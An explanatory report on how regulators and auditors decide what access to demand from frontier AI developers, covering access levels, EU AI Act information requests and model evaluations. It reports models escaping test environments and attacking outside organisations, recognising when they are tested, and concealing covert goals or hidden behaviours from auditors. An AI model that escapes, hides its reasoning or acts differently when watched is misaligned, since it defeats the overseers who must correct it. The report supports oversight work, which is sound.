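# Regulators' and auditors' discretion over access to frontier AI systems

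## What it means to decide the scope of an AI audit

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In an audit, outsiders examine such a company to check whether its models and safety practices match what it claims or what the law requires. These outsiders may be private auditors working under contract, staff of government institutes that test models by agreement with the developer, or regulators with legal power to demand documents and answers. Someone first has to make a scope decision, which determines the systems, records, people and questions that an audit or investigation may reach.

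There is usually more than one lawful way to set an audit's scope, and discretion is the freedom to choose among them. Some discretion is unavoidable because auditors learn what they need to see partly by doing the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, would let auditors change the scope as issues emerge.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is training a new model when the model gets out of its test environment and into another company's computers. A regulator opens an inquiry and asks for the full transcripts of the training run, which record everything the model read, wrote and did in its exercises. The developer instead offers a twelve-page summary by its own safety staff. The regulator must decide whether to insist on the transcripts, and the developer must decide how much to withhold. Later, someone will decide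 how much the public gets to read about the case.

### Why documents and queries are not enough

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from the developer's published reports and from using the finished product. Brundage and colleagues call such information valuable but insufficient. It rarely shows the exact conditions under which the developer ran a test, whether the result holds elsewhere, or whether the developer softened or left out bad findings.

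Auditors who query a model directly can rely less on the developer's account of it, but their tests can still miss failures. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can never, without further assumptions, show that none does. Testers can't try every possible input, so they choose the ones they think relevant, and their results depend on that choice. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

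A newer difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In experiments on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), traditional alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend) produced signs of test awareness roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often as ordinary use did. Simulations of ordinary use came within 2.6 times the real rate. This matters for access because a good simulation requires knowledge of ordinary use, and the developer holds most of the records. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), evaluators at Britain's AI Security Institute likewise began their measurements by collecting records of models at work in real deployments. They think some test awareness may be unavoidable, since nobody yet gives models the most dangerous tasks in earnest. *The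 Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that results from such tests can still be informative, but that they support narrower claims about how a model will behave once in use.

### The levels of access

A level of access is how deep an outsider can look. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built and deployed a system. With published documents at the bottom and work inside the company at the top, the order is roughly this:

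| Level of access | What the outsider gets | What newly comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Model reports, safety policies, public statements | What the developer claims and which tests it chose to report |
| Queries (black-box) | A connection for sending inputs and reading outputs | How the model responds to questions the developer did not publish or ask |
| Partial internals (grey-box) | For example, the probability the model gave to each possible next word | How close the model came to an answer it did not give |
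| Full internals (white-box) | The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its internal signals as it runs | What the model represents internally, and abilities that lie dormant under its safety training |
| Development records (outside-the-box) | Training data, source code, earlier versions, transcripts, internal test results | Behaviour that appeared in training and no longer shows in the finished model |
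| Staff and live systems (embedded) | Interviews, meetings, direct use of internal tools | Whether safeguards work in daily practice as the documents describe |

Casper and colleagues give an example of what access to a model's internals adds to an audit. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. By querying the model, she can look for pandering in its answers. If she also has access to the internals, she can test whether the model's internal signals differ between a conservative user and a liberal one. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander than a large number of answers that show no pandering.

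Development records also matter because they can show how a model's behavior changed during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's covert pursuit of its own goal can increase during training and then become hard to see, because the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to word it innocently. The paper also cites measurements from the training of OpenAI's o3, during which the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An auditor with only the finished model sees the result of such changes but not the changes themselves, which is the invented regulator's best argument for wanting the actual transcripts.

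Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, staff and records. They can catch faults that would not appear in any document, such as a monitor that misses some of the developer's AI agents because a setting mislabels their activity.

The table oversimplifies. An auditor may have the weights but know nothing about the training data, or the other way round. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it and time to work as separate matters. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without settling what that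 means in practice, so somebody still has to use discretion. The paper also suggests a scale for how much a developer discloses about its internal tests. At the low end, the company only makes assertions about the results. At the high end, its disclosure includes full reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. The twelve-page summary would sit towards the low end.

Deeper access does not automatically produce better findings, however. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then tried to identify the behaviour using different tools, with ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat access and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for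 the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's internals did worse than the best query tools. With one that pushed the target's internal signals towards honesty, the investigator succeeded 22.3% of the time.

This result is a reason not to ask for weights automatically, but it is weaker evidence that queries suffice. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often failed to use evidence that a tool had turned up, so a skilled human team might learn more from the internals. The best query tools also lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit. And those tools relied on permissions that a chat window does not offer, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, so an auditor would still have had to ask for them.

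### What outsiders demand, what developers withhold, what anyone publishes

Scope decisions come in three kinds, and different people often make them.

In a demand, the regulator or auditor specifies what it wants to see. It may ask for documents, as the European Commission does in its requests for information, or for access to the model itself, as in the Commission's access decisions.

Developers can limit an audit's scope by withholding information, whether they refuse outright, hand over a summary or let time run out. This power is considerable in private audits. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant access to non-public information usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that these developers can strongly influence the work's timing, scope and publication. They want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses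 access without adequate justification, as financial auditors already do. In *Embedded Assessments*, Charnock and colleagues want the developer to grant any request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason.

The choice of what to publish determines what people outside the audit learn from it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They warn that a bare statement can create a false sense of security if people take the company's participation as proof that its practices are sound.

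An audit can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. For example, a regulator can read every transcript and publish nothing, or publish a long report on a small sample that the developer picked.

### Asking too much and asking too little

The access that informs an auditor also makes leaks more harmful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Courts can also order companies to hand over documents, as a federal judge did with a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One.

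Audits are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, $1 million or more at the next, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Records are expensive to analyse as well as to produce. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators' AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. If the hypothetical regulator obtains its full set of transcripts but has no budget to analyse them, it takes on the risk of a leak for very little benefit.

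Officials can also use a broad demand to punish a company they dislike while sparing its rivals, because answering it takes up lawyers' and engineers' time even if the inquiry finds nothing. Brundage and colleagues cite this risk in arguing for private auditors, saying that spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. But a private auditor often depends on income from the company it audits, so they also call for other ways of paying auditors.

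That dependence is one reason an overseer may ask for too little. Capture, in which an overseer comes to share the interests of those it oversees, can also develop through long contact and the hope of a later job. Overseers may also ask for too little because they are short of staff, since few organisations are qualified to do this work. Another cause is deference, which is built into current practice. At the lowest level of assurance, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of what the AI industry does now, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment or an undisclosed training run. Developers have encouraged overseers to expect limited access. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues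 cite and call unsubstantiated.

Regulators meet more resistance when they ask for too much access than when they ask for too little. A developer knows when it faces an excessive demand, and it has lawyers and can object. When a regulator asks for too little, the people who bear the risk usually never learn what it failed to request, and few legal systems give them an easy way to complain.

### Secrets, proportionality and review

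A business secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects from disclosure. The protection limits what a regulator may do with the information, above all whether it may pass it on or publish it, but usually does not entitle a company to withhold it from the regulator. In the invented case, the transcripts would reveal the exercises used to train the developer's models, which competitors would want to see. A private auditor has no legal power to override an objection based on secrecy and must rely on what the contract allows.

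The usual compromise is redaction, which means removing protected passages from a document before others see it. This works only if someone checks the redactions, since readers may not be able to tell whether a missing passage was secret or just embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information while the evaluator keeps editorial control and discloses whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

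Proportionality requires that a demand go no further than its lawful purpose needs. A European court applying it will typically ask whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would do as well, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The developer in the example would argue that a sample is enough. It would have a point, because, as Charnock and colleagues note, material of this kind is sensitive mainly in bulk. The regulator would reply that it cannot tell which weeks of training matter until it has read them. A sample chosen by the developer would not address that concern, but a random sample drawn by the regulator and read by its staff on the developer's premises might satisfy both.

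If they cannot agree, the developer may challenge the demand. An internal appeal goes to another official or panel within the body that made it. This is quick, and the reviewer can often substitute a better decision, but the reviewer belongs to the same institution. A court is outside that institution and can annul the demand, but it may take years, and judges mostly ask whether the demand was lawful, leaving the regulator some discretion over whether it was wise. The timing of the review matters as much as the forum. If the developer must comply or be punished before a neutral decision-maker has examined the demand, it may win its case only after the regulator has read everything. Review before compliance avoids this, but the developer may then withhold the transcripts for months while it continues training the model.

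Private audits also need a way to settle disputes over scope. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone rule on the objection. Brundage and colleagues want fast, independent mediation so that these disputes cannot stall the audit.

Four questions bring out how any of these arrangements distributes power:

1. Who decides? In the example it could be the official who signs the demand, a superior who must approve it, or in practice the developer, if the official accepts the summary.
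2. By what standard? The regulator might need to show that the transcripts are necessary to explain the incident, or merely that they are relevant to it.
3. Does the decision-maker give reasons, and does anyone publish them? The developer can contest a demand more easily if it knows why the regulator rejected the summary. Outsiders can judge a decision to accept the summary only if they learn of it and of the grounds.
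4. Who can overturn the decision, and when? The developer may be able to go to a court before it hands over the transcripts, or only afterwards. The company whose computers the model entered may have no way to challenge the regulator for settling for twelve pages.

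## The European Union's first requests for information

The European Union's AI Act is a 2024 law on AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. The AI Office in the European Commission, the Union's executive, supervises the developers of those models. It has been able to enforce the Act against them since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Three weeks later, it sent its first formal requests for information under Article 91 of the Act, which gives officials wide discretion over whom to ask and what to ask for. They have explained little in public about how they use that discretion.

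### How a request works

The European Commission's *Article 91* page reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a formal request. These talks can help officials find out which records exist, but the developer has no right to insist on them.

The Commission may then ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require the developer to draw up. For every general-purpose model, Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build the model into their products, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must run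 tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Beyond this documentation, the Commission may ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. This phrase gives the Commission most of its discretion over what to request.

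A request can also start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel must submit a "duly substantiated" request to the Commission, which may pass it on to the developer if access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. Under a 2025 rule that appears in Springlex's *Article 16 Processing the request for assistance* (2025), the AI Office makes that assessment and must take trade secrets into account.

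Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer may answer on the developer's behalf, but the developer remains fully responsible for errors. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline, and neither does *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out procedures for enforcing the Act. Officials must weigh the interests of everyone concerned when they set a deadline, and they may extend it if the developer gives good reasons before it expires. The regulation has detailed rules on evaluating models and imposing fines, but no specific procedure for requests for information.

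Because the request states a purpose, the developer can check whether each question serves that purpose. But it can't check the evidence that led officials to ask, because under the implementing regulation the Commission gives a company access to its case file only after sending the company preliminary findings, the last formal stage before a possible fine.

### What "necessary" leaves to the AI Office

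The word "necessary" limits requests for additional information to what is needed to assess one developer's compliance with one law. The AI Office could not use Article 91 to collect facts for industrial policy or out of curiosity about a new training method. It also could not demand proof that a model meets a duty that does not yet apply to it. As Arab 48 notes, models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so officials have to consider each model's release date and type as well as which company developed it.

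Within those limits, officials have wide discretion over what they ask. Article 91 does not require them to suspect a breach, so they can send questions to a company with a clean record. The duties in Article 55 are also broad. They include assessing and reducing systemic risks, so almost any record of how a model behaved, or how staff reacted, may help establish whether a developer met them.

Both sides in the hypothetical dispute over training transcripts could appeal to this wording. Whether a sample would be enough depends on how certain the regulator needs to be that the developer complied, and Article 91 sets no standard for that.

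The article also requires requests prompted by the panel to be both necessary and proportionate, but its paragraph on the Commission's own requests mentions only necessity. This difference may matter little in practice, since European institutions must act proportionately anyway. On the most natural reading, the necessity condition does not apply to the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require.

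The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets a stricter limit on requests for some of that documentation. Under its transparency chapter, the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), the AI Office may request only those items on a standard form that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. This is narrower than Article 91 in one way, but wider in that the AI Office has more tasks than assessing one developer's compliance. It is doubtful whether a developer could hold the Commission to this limit, since the code is voluntary.

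### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because two outlets had reported the requests by the 26th (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*; Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcing the Act, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote on the weekend of the 29th (AFP, on Boursorama).

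One set of questions concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. With answers from several companies, the AI Office could compare the private terms on which they give evaluators access.

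The other set of requests concerned copyright and training data. Euractiv reported that many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none at all. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the required form or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

Sources differ on how many companies received which questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that "more than 30" companies received the copyright questions, while Borak and AFP give that figure as the total for both subjects. Both accounts may be right, since Mätzler describes additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, which suggests that a smaller group also answered the security questions. The Commission has not said how large that group was.

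According to Virkkunen and others, the AI Office asked companies to explain their practices. No report mentions a demand for model weights or training transcripts. The answers are therefore the developers' own accounts, although the risk of a fine for misleading statements gives companies a reason to be careful. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can demand access to the model itself under Article 92.

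### "Simple" requests and the fine for refusing

Mätzler reports that the August documents were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because elsewhere in the Act, under Article 75a, a company does not have to answer a simple request. Article 75a, which a July 2026 amendment added, covers certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including those that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The GPT models behind ChatGPT fall under Article 91.

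Under Article 75a, the AI Office can ask for information "by simple request or by decision". According to Mondaq, the final law lets a company decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be incorrect or misleading. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that EU governments had put the same exemption into their draft of the amendment. Article 75a also requires a decision to inform the company of its right to have the Court of Justice of the European Union review it.

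Article 91 has no such distinction. It provides that the developer "shall supply the information requested", whatever title the official puts on the letter.

| | Request to a model developer (Article 91) | Simple request about an AI system (Article 75a) | Decision about an AI system (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grounds for a fine | No answer, or an incorrect, incomplete or misleading one | An incorrect or misleading answer | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
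| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7.5 million or 1% of annual worldwide turnover | €7.5 million or 1% of annual worldwide turnover |
| Must mention court review | No | No | Yes |

The table may also explain why two sources give different maximum fines for refusing a request under Article 91. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives 3% or €15 million. The law sets the same maximum for failing to answer, giving a misleading answer and breaking the Act's substantive rules. Christoph may have taken the 1% figure from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems.

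The difference between a 1% and a 3% ceiling is considerable for a large company. Christoph estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, so 1% would be about €3 billion. The equal ceilings also affect incentives, because a developer with a serious breach to hide might prefer to refuse to answer if the maximum fine for refusing were only a third of the maximum for the breach. Actual fines can still differ, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the conduct and keep the fine proportionate.

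A developer that refuses a request can still delay a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and only then considers a fine. Neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires that second request, so a developer that ignores the first cannot count on receiving another. A request also restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine. It is less clear whether a developer can have the request itself annulled in court.

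### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The officials were still deciding whether to follow up "more formally".

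By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* noted that the Commission had not previously named any recipients. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarised that report. The AI Office's choice was close to the hypothetical regulator's choice over the twelve-page summary, and its officials asked for more. They have not published what they found missing.

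The AI Office sent more questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen disclosed the questions a few days later to four journalists in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She also said that developers did not always know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press.

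Her remark points to a weakness in any power to request information. A request must specify what the regulator wants, and an official can't specify an incident that nobody has reported. The AI Office therefore asked an open question about the total number of incidents. That helps if the developer has kept count, but a company can honestly leave out an incident it hasn't noticed. The AI Office also has other sources. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. Whistleblowers may be the most useful, since they can tell officials which records exist and where to look.

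The sequence of requests is uncertain. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission approached the companies in October. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a less reliable source, reports two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November. If that is right, the companies had less than three weeks to answer the November questions.

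In early December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Some coverage had described an investigation as early as October, including *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The implementing regulation allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings, so it can demand the same records from the companies either way.

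### Who gets asked

The Commission has not published the August requests or named the companies that received them. Borak reports that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab 48 adds that some are Chinese. Most other public information about the requests comes from Virkkunen's interviews and speeches, in which she chose what to disclose.

Disclosing the requests could harm the companies that receive them. Investors and customers may assume that a company has broken the law, although a request does not mean that it has. Questions about how a company protects its models could also help someone steal one. The Commission could still publish a standard questionnaire with the sensitive parts removed, or a count of recipients by subject. Without either, outsiders cannot tell whether similar companies received similar questions. The secrecy also makes it harder for the Commission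 to answer Donald Trump's accusation, which Bloomberg mentions, that the EU uses its technology laws to target American firms.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. Skipping the request saves effort if the dialogue has already produced the answers. But informal talks lack the stated purpose, deadline and warning about fines that Article 91 requires in a request. A company on good terms with officials may therefore give them less reliable information than one that has had less contact with them.

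The Commission can also treat developers differently based on whether they have signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed it, while Meta had not when Christoph wrote in May 2026. According to Christoph, the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines and tells other developers to expect more requests and to provide more detail. Article 91 does not mention the Code, but Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

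The best argument for treating signatories more lightly is that the AI Office already knows more about them. They have committed to particular measures and documents, so officials know what to look for. A developer that complies in its own way must first explain its approach, so more questions may be "necessary". The AI Office is also short of people. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that it have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. Lighter treatment also gives developers a reason to sign, and a common format makes their answers easier to compare.

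However, a signature shows officials only what a company has promised to do, and they need evidence of what it has done. Most of the companies that build the most capable models have signed, so a general preference for signatories would direct attention away from many of the models that could do the most harm. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before their models broke into other organisations' systems. The preference also makes signing the Code less voluntary, although the law leaves companies free to decline. If Meta receives twice as many questions because it declined to sign, it can't show unequal treatment without knowing what its rivals had to answer.

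A company's signature on the Code seems a good reason to ask it fewer questions about how it has organised its compliance, but a poor reason to ask fewer about whether its safeguards work. Officials appear to have made a similar distinction with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed but still received specific questions about the attacks. The copyright requests also went to companies because of what they had failed to do. Without the list of recipients, it is impossible to tell whether signing the Code reduced the number of security questions in August.

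### Incidents during internal testing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outsiders during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from a test.

Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service, and the Act's wording gives him considerable support. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers who place general-purpose models on the Union's market. The definition of such a model, which appears in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development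 or prototyping before they reach the market. A break-in also hardly resembles placing a product on the market.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, offered a compromise in which the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could enforce it once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it does not show that the legislature granted it. Article 2 refers to placing a model on the market, which is different from a model harming a company in that market.

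Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. As KultureGeek notes, it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that arise from development, and that duty would mean little if it began only at release. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Scannell's side can answer that Article 55 applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, and that the definition excludes unreleased models.

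Whether the Commission has a case may therefore depend on which models caused the incidents. The exclusion covers a model only before it reaches the market, so a developer could not easily rely on it for a test of a model it was already selling in Europe. The AI Office asked the companies in November which models were responsible.

The Commission also needs weaker grounds to ask a question than to impose a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models in Europe and have duties for those models, whatever the status of their unreleased ones. If an agent escaped from a test because of weak security or careless risk assessment, the same faults may affect the models on sale. Questions about the escape would then be necessary to assess compliance, even if the escape broke no rule. Questions about an unreleased model that have no bearing on the models a company sells would be much harder to defend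 under Scannell's reading.

Even if the courts accepted the official's compromise, it would leave a gap, because the Commission's power would begin only once a model had escaped. A model that tries to leave its test environment and fails has no effect on the European market, so its developer could argue that Article 91 gives the AI Office no right to ask about the attempt. Records of failed attempts are among the most useful information a regulator could have before a later one succeeds.

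## European Union decisions to open a model for evaluation

Article 92 of the AI Act lets officials compare a developer's answers to a request for information with the model itself. To do this, they adopt an access decision, which orders the developer to open the model and can include access to its weights.

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 of 20 July 2026 sets out the details of decisions to open a model for evaluation. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The regulation gives officials wide discretion over how deeply they examine a model, and developers have few ways to contest that choice before they have to comply.

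### When the Commission may open a model

*Article 92*, as published on the European Commission's site, allows an evaluation on two grounds. Under one, the AI Office may test any general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, but only if it has formally requested information under Article 91 and the answers were insufficient.

The law does not define "insufficient". A developer might argue that information is insufficient only if questions go unanswered, so a complete reply rules out an evaluation. Officials could respond that a reply they can't verify is also insufficient. Their reading seems better, since otherwise a developer could avoid a test by sending a complete but false answer. It also removes most of the limit on officials' discretion, because they can verify very few claims about how a model behaves from documents alone.

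OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered their first documents about their models' attacks rather than supplying them under Article 91. Gaps in those documents therefore could not justify an evaluation on this ground, but gaps in the companies' later answers to formal requests could.

The other ground for an evaluation is systemic risk, meaning risk on a European scale from the most capable models. The AI Office may investigate such risk without an earlier request or a suspected breach. It may do so "in particular" after the scientific panel sends a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a model, but the words "in particular" mean that an alert is not required. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate from requests to evaluations to corrective measures, but with a frontier model officials can skip the requests.

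Whichever ground it relies on, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board gives an opinion but has no veto. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Board met on 18 November and expected to meet again in early March. An urgent evaluation could hardly wait months for a meeting, so the AI Office would presumably consult the members in writing.

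An access decision must state its purpose, as a request for information must, but it must also give reasons. It may therefore be the developer's first chance to learn why officials found its answers inadequate. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before either step, and before an access decision the dialogue covers internal tests and safeguards.

It is less clear whether the Commission can open a model that is not yet on the market. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not mention release, so the dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing applies here too. An access decision about an unreleased model would probably be the easiest kind for a developer to contest.

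Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article does not mention an evaluation for these requests, so read literally, it allows them without one. In practice, officials would struggle to show that a recall was "necessary and appropriate" if nobody had tested the model. If a developer offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission may make the developer's commitments binding and close the matter.

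### What an access decision can demand

Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires the decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, including the time limit, so the developer knows what it must open and what it may keep closed. The Commission may also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Without a minimum, a developer could grant access over a line so slow that the testers ran out of time. Providing access takes up computing capacity that the developer could have sold or used for research.

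The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The regulation then lists what it may include:

| What the Commission can demand | What it does for the evaluation | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through a software connection (an API) | Testers can run thousands of questions automatically | Computing capacity, and some exposure of how the model behaves |
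| Source code | Testers can check whether filters and monitors work as the documents describe | Exposure of engineering methods that rivals would like to copy |
| Model weights | Testers can retrain the model to bring out dormant abilities | A risk of theft that nobody can reverse, since a thief with the weights can run the model |
| Reading and changing the model's state while it runs | Testers can see internal signals and alter them in the middle of a task | Engineers' time, and exposure of the model's design |
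| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Testers can look for ways for the model to get out or a thief to get in | Entry to systems that may also hold customers' data and other models |
| The same levels of access as employees | Testers can use internal tools and see versions without the public product's filters | Vetting and supervising outsiders, and keeping them away from unrelated projects |

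Constantin reported that the AI Office's questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A developer can answer yes in good faith and be wrong, and access to infrastructure would let officials check the answer.

"Appropriate" is a loose standard. Another paragraph of the same article is stricter, referring to the elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation. A developer could use that word to argue that the Commission should not take the weights when queries would be enough. But what counts as necessary depends largely on how officials describe their objective. Queries are enough if they want to know whether the product on sale refuses to help with a cyberattack. If they want to know whether the model could help once someone had removed its safety training, they have a good case for taking the weights.

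The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Such constraints could include a cap on queries, or a filter that blocks dangerous questions when the testers want to measure what the model can do without the filter.

Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights. The Commission's own rules do include weights, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* shows that the consultation draft already listed them. Article 92 seems broad enough to cover them, because it also permits "further appropriate technical means and tools" and gives source code only as an example. A model consists largely of its weights, so it would be odd if access to the model excluded them. A developer's claim that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislature withheld would therefore probably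 be weak.

Developers have a better argument for refusing access to things that are not part of a model. Article 92 provides for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Training transcripts, internal emails and interviews with staff are hard to fit under those words, and the hypothetical regulator who wants the full transcripts of a training run would do better to demand them under Article 91. The phrase about employees' levels of access probably lets testers do with the model what an employee can do, without obliging any employee to talk to them. Evaluators who work inside a company under contract may get more access to staff and internal records.

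Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access also leaves out evidence of how developers decide what "safe" means, which test counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The law does not make developers disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her point applies to an Article 92 evaluation, since evaluators can use the weights to find out what a model can do, but not why the company thought that acceptable.

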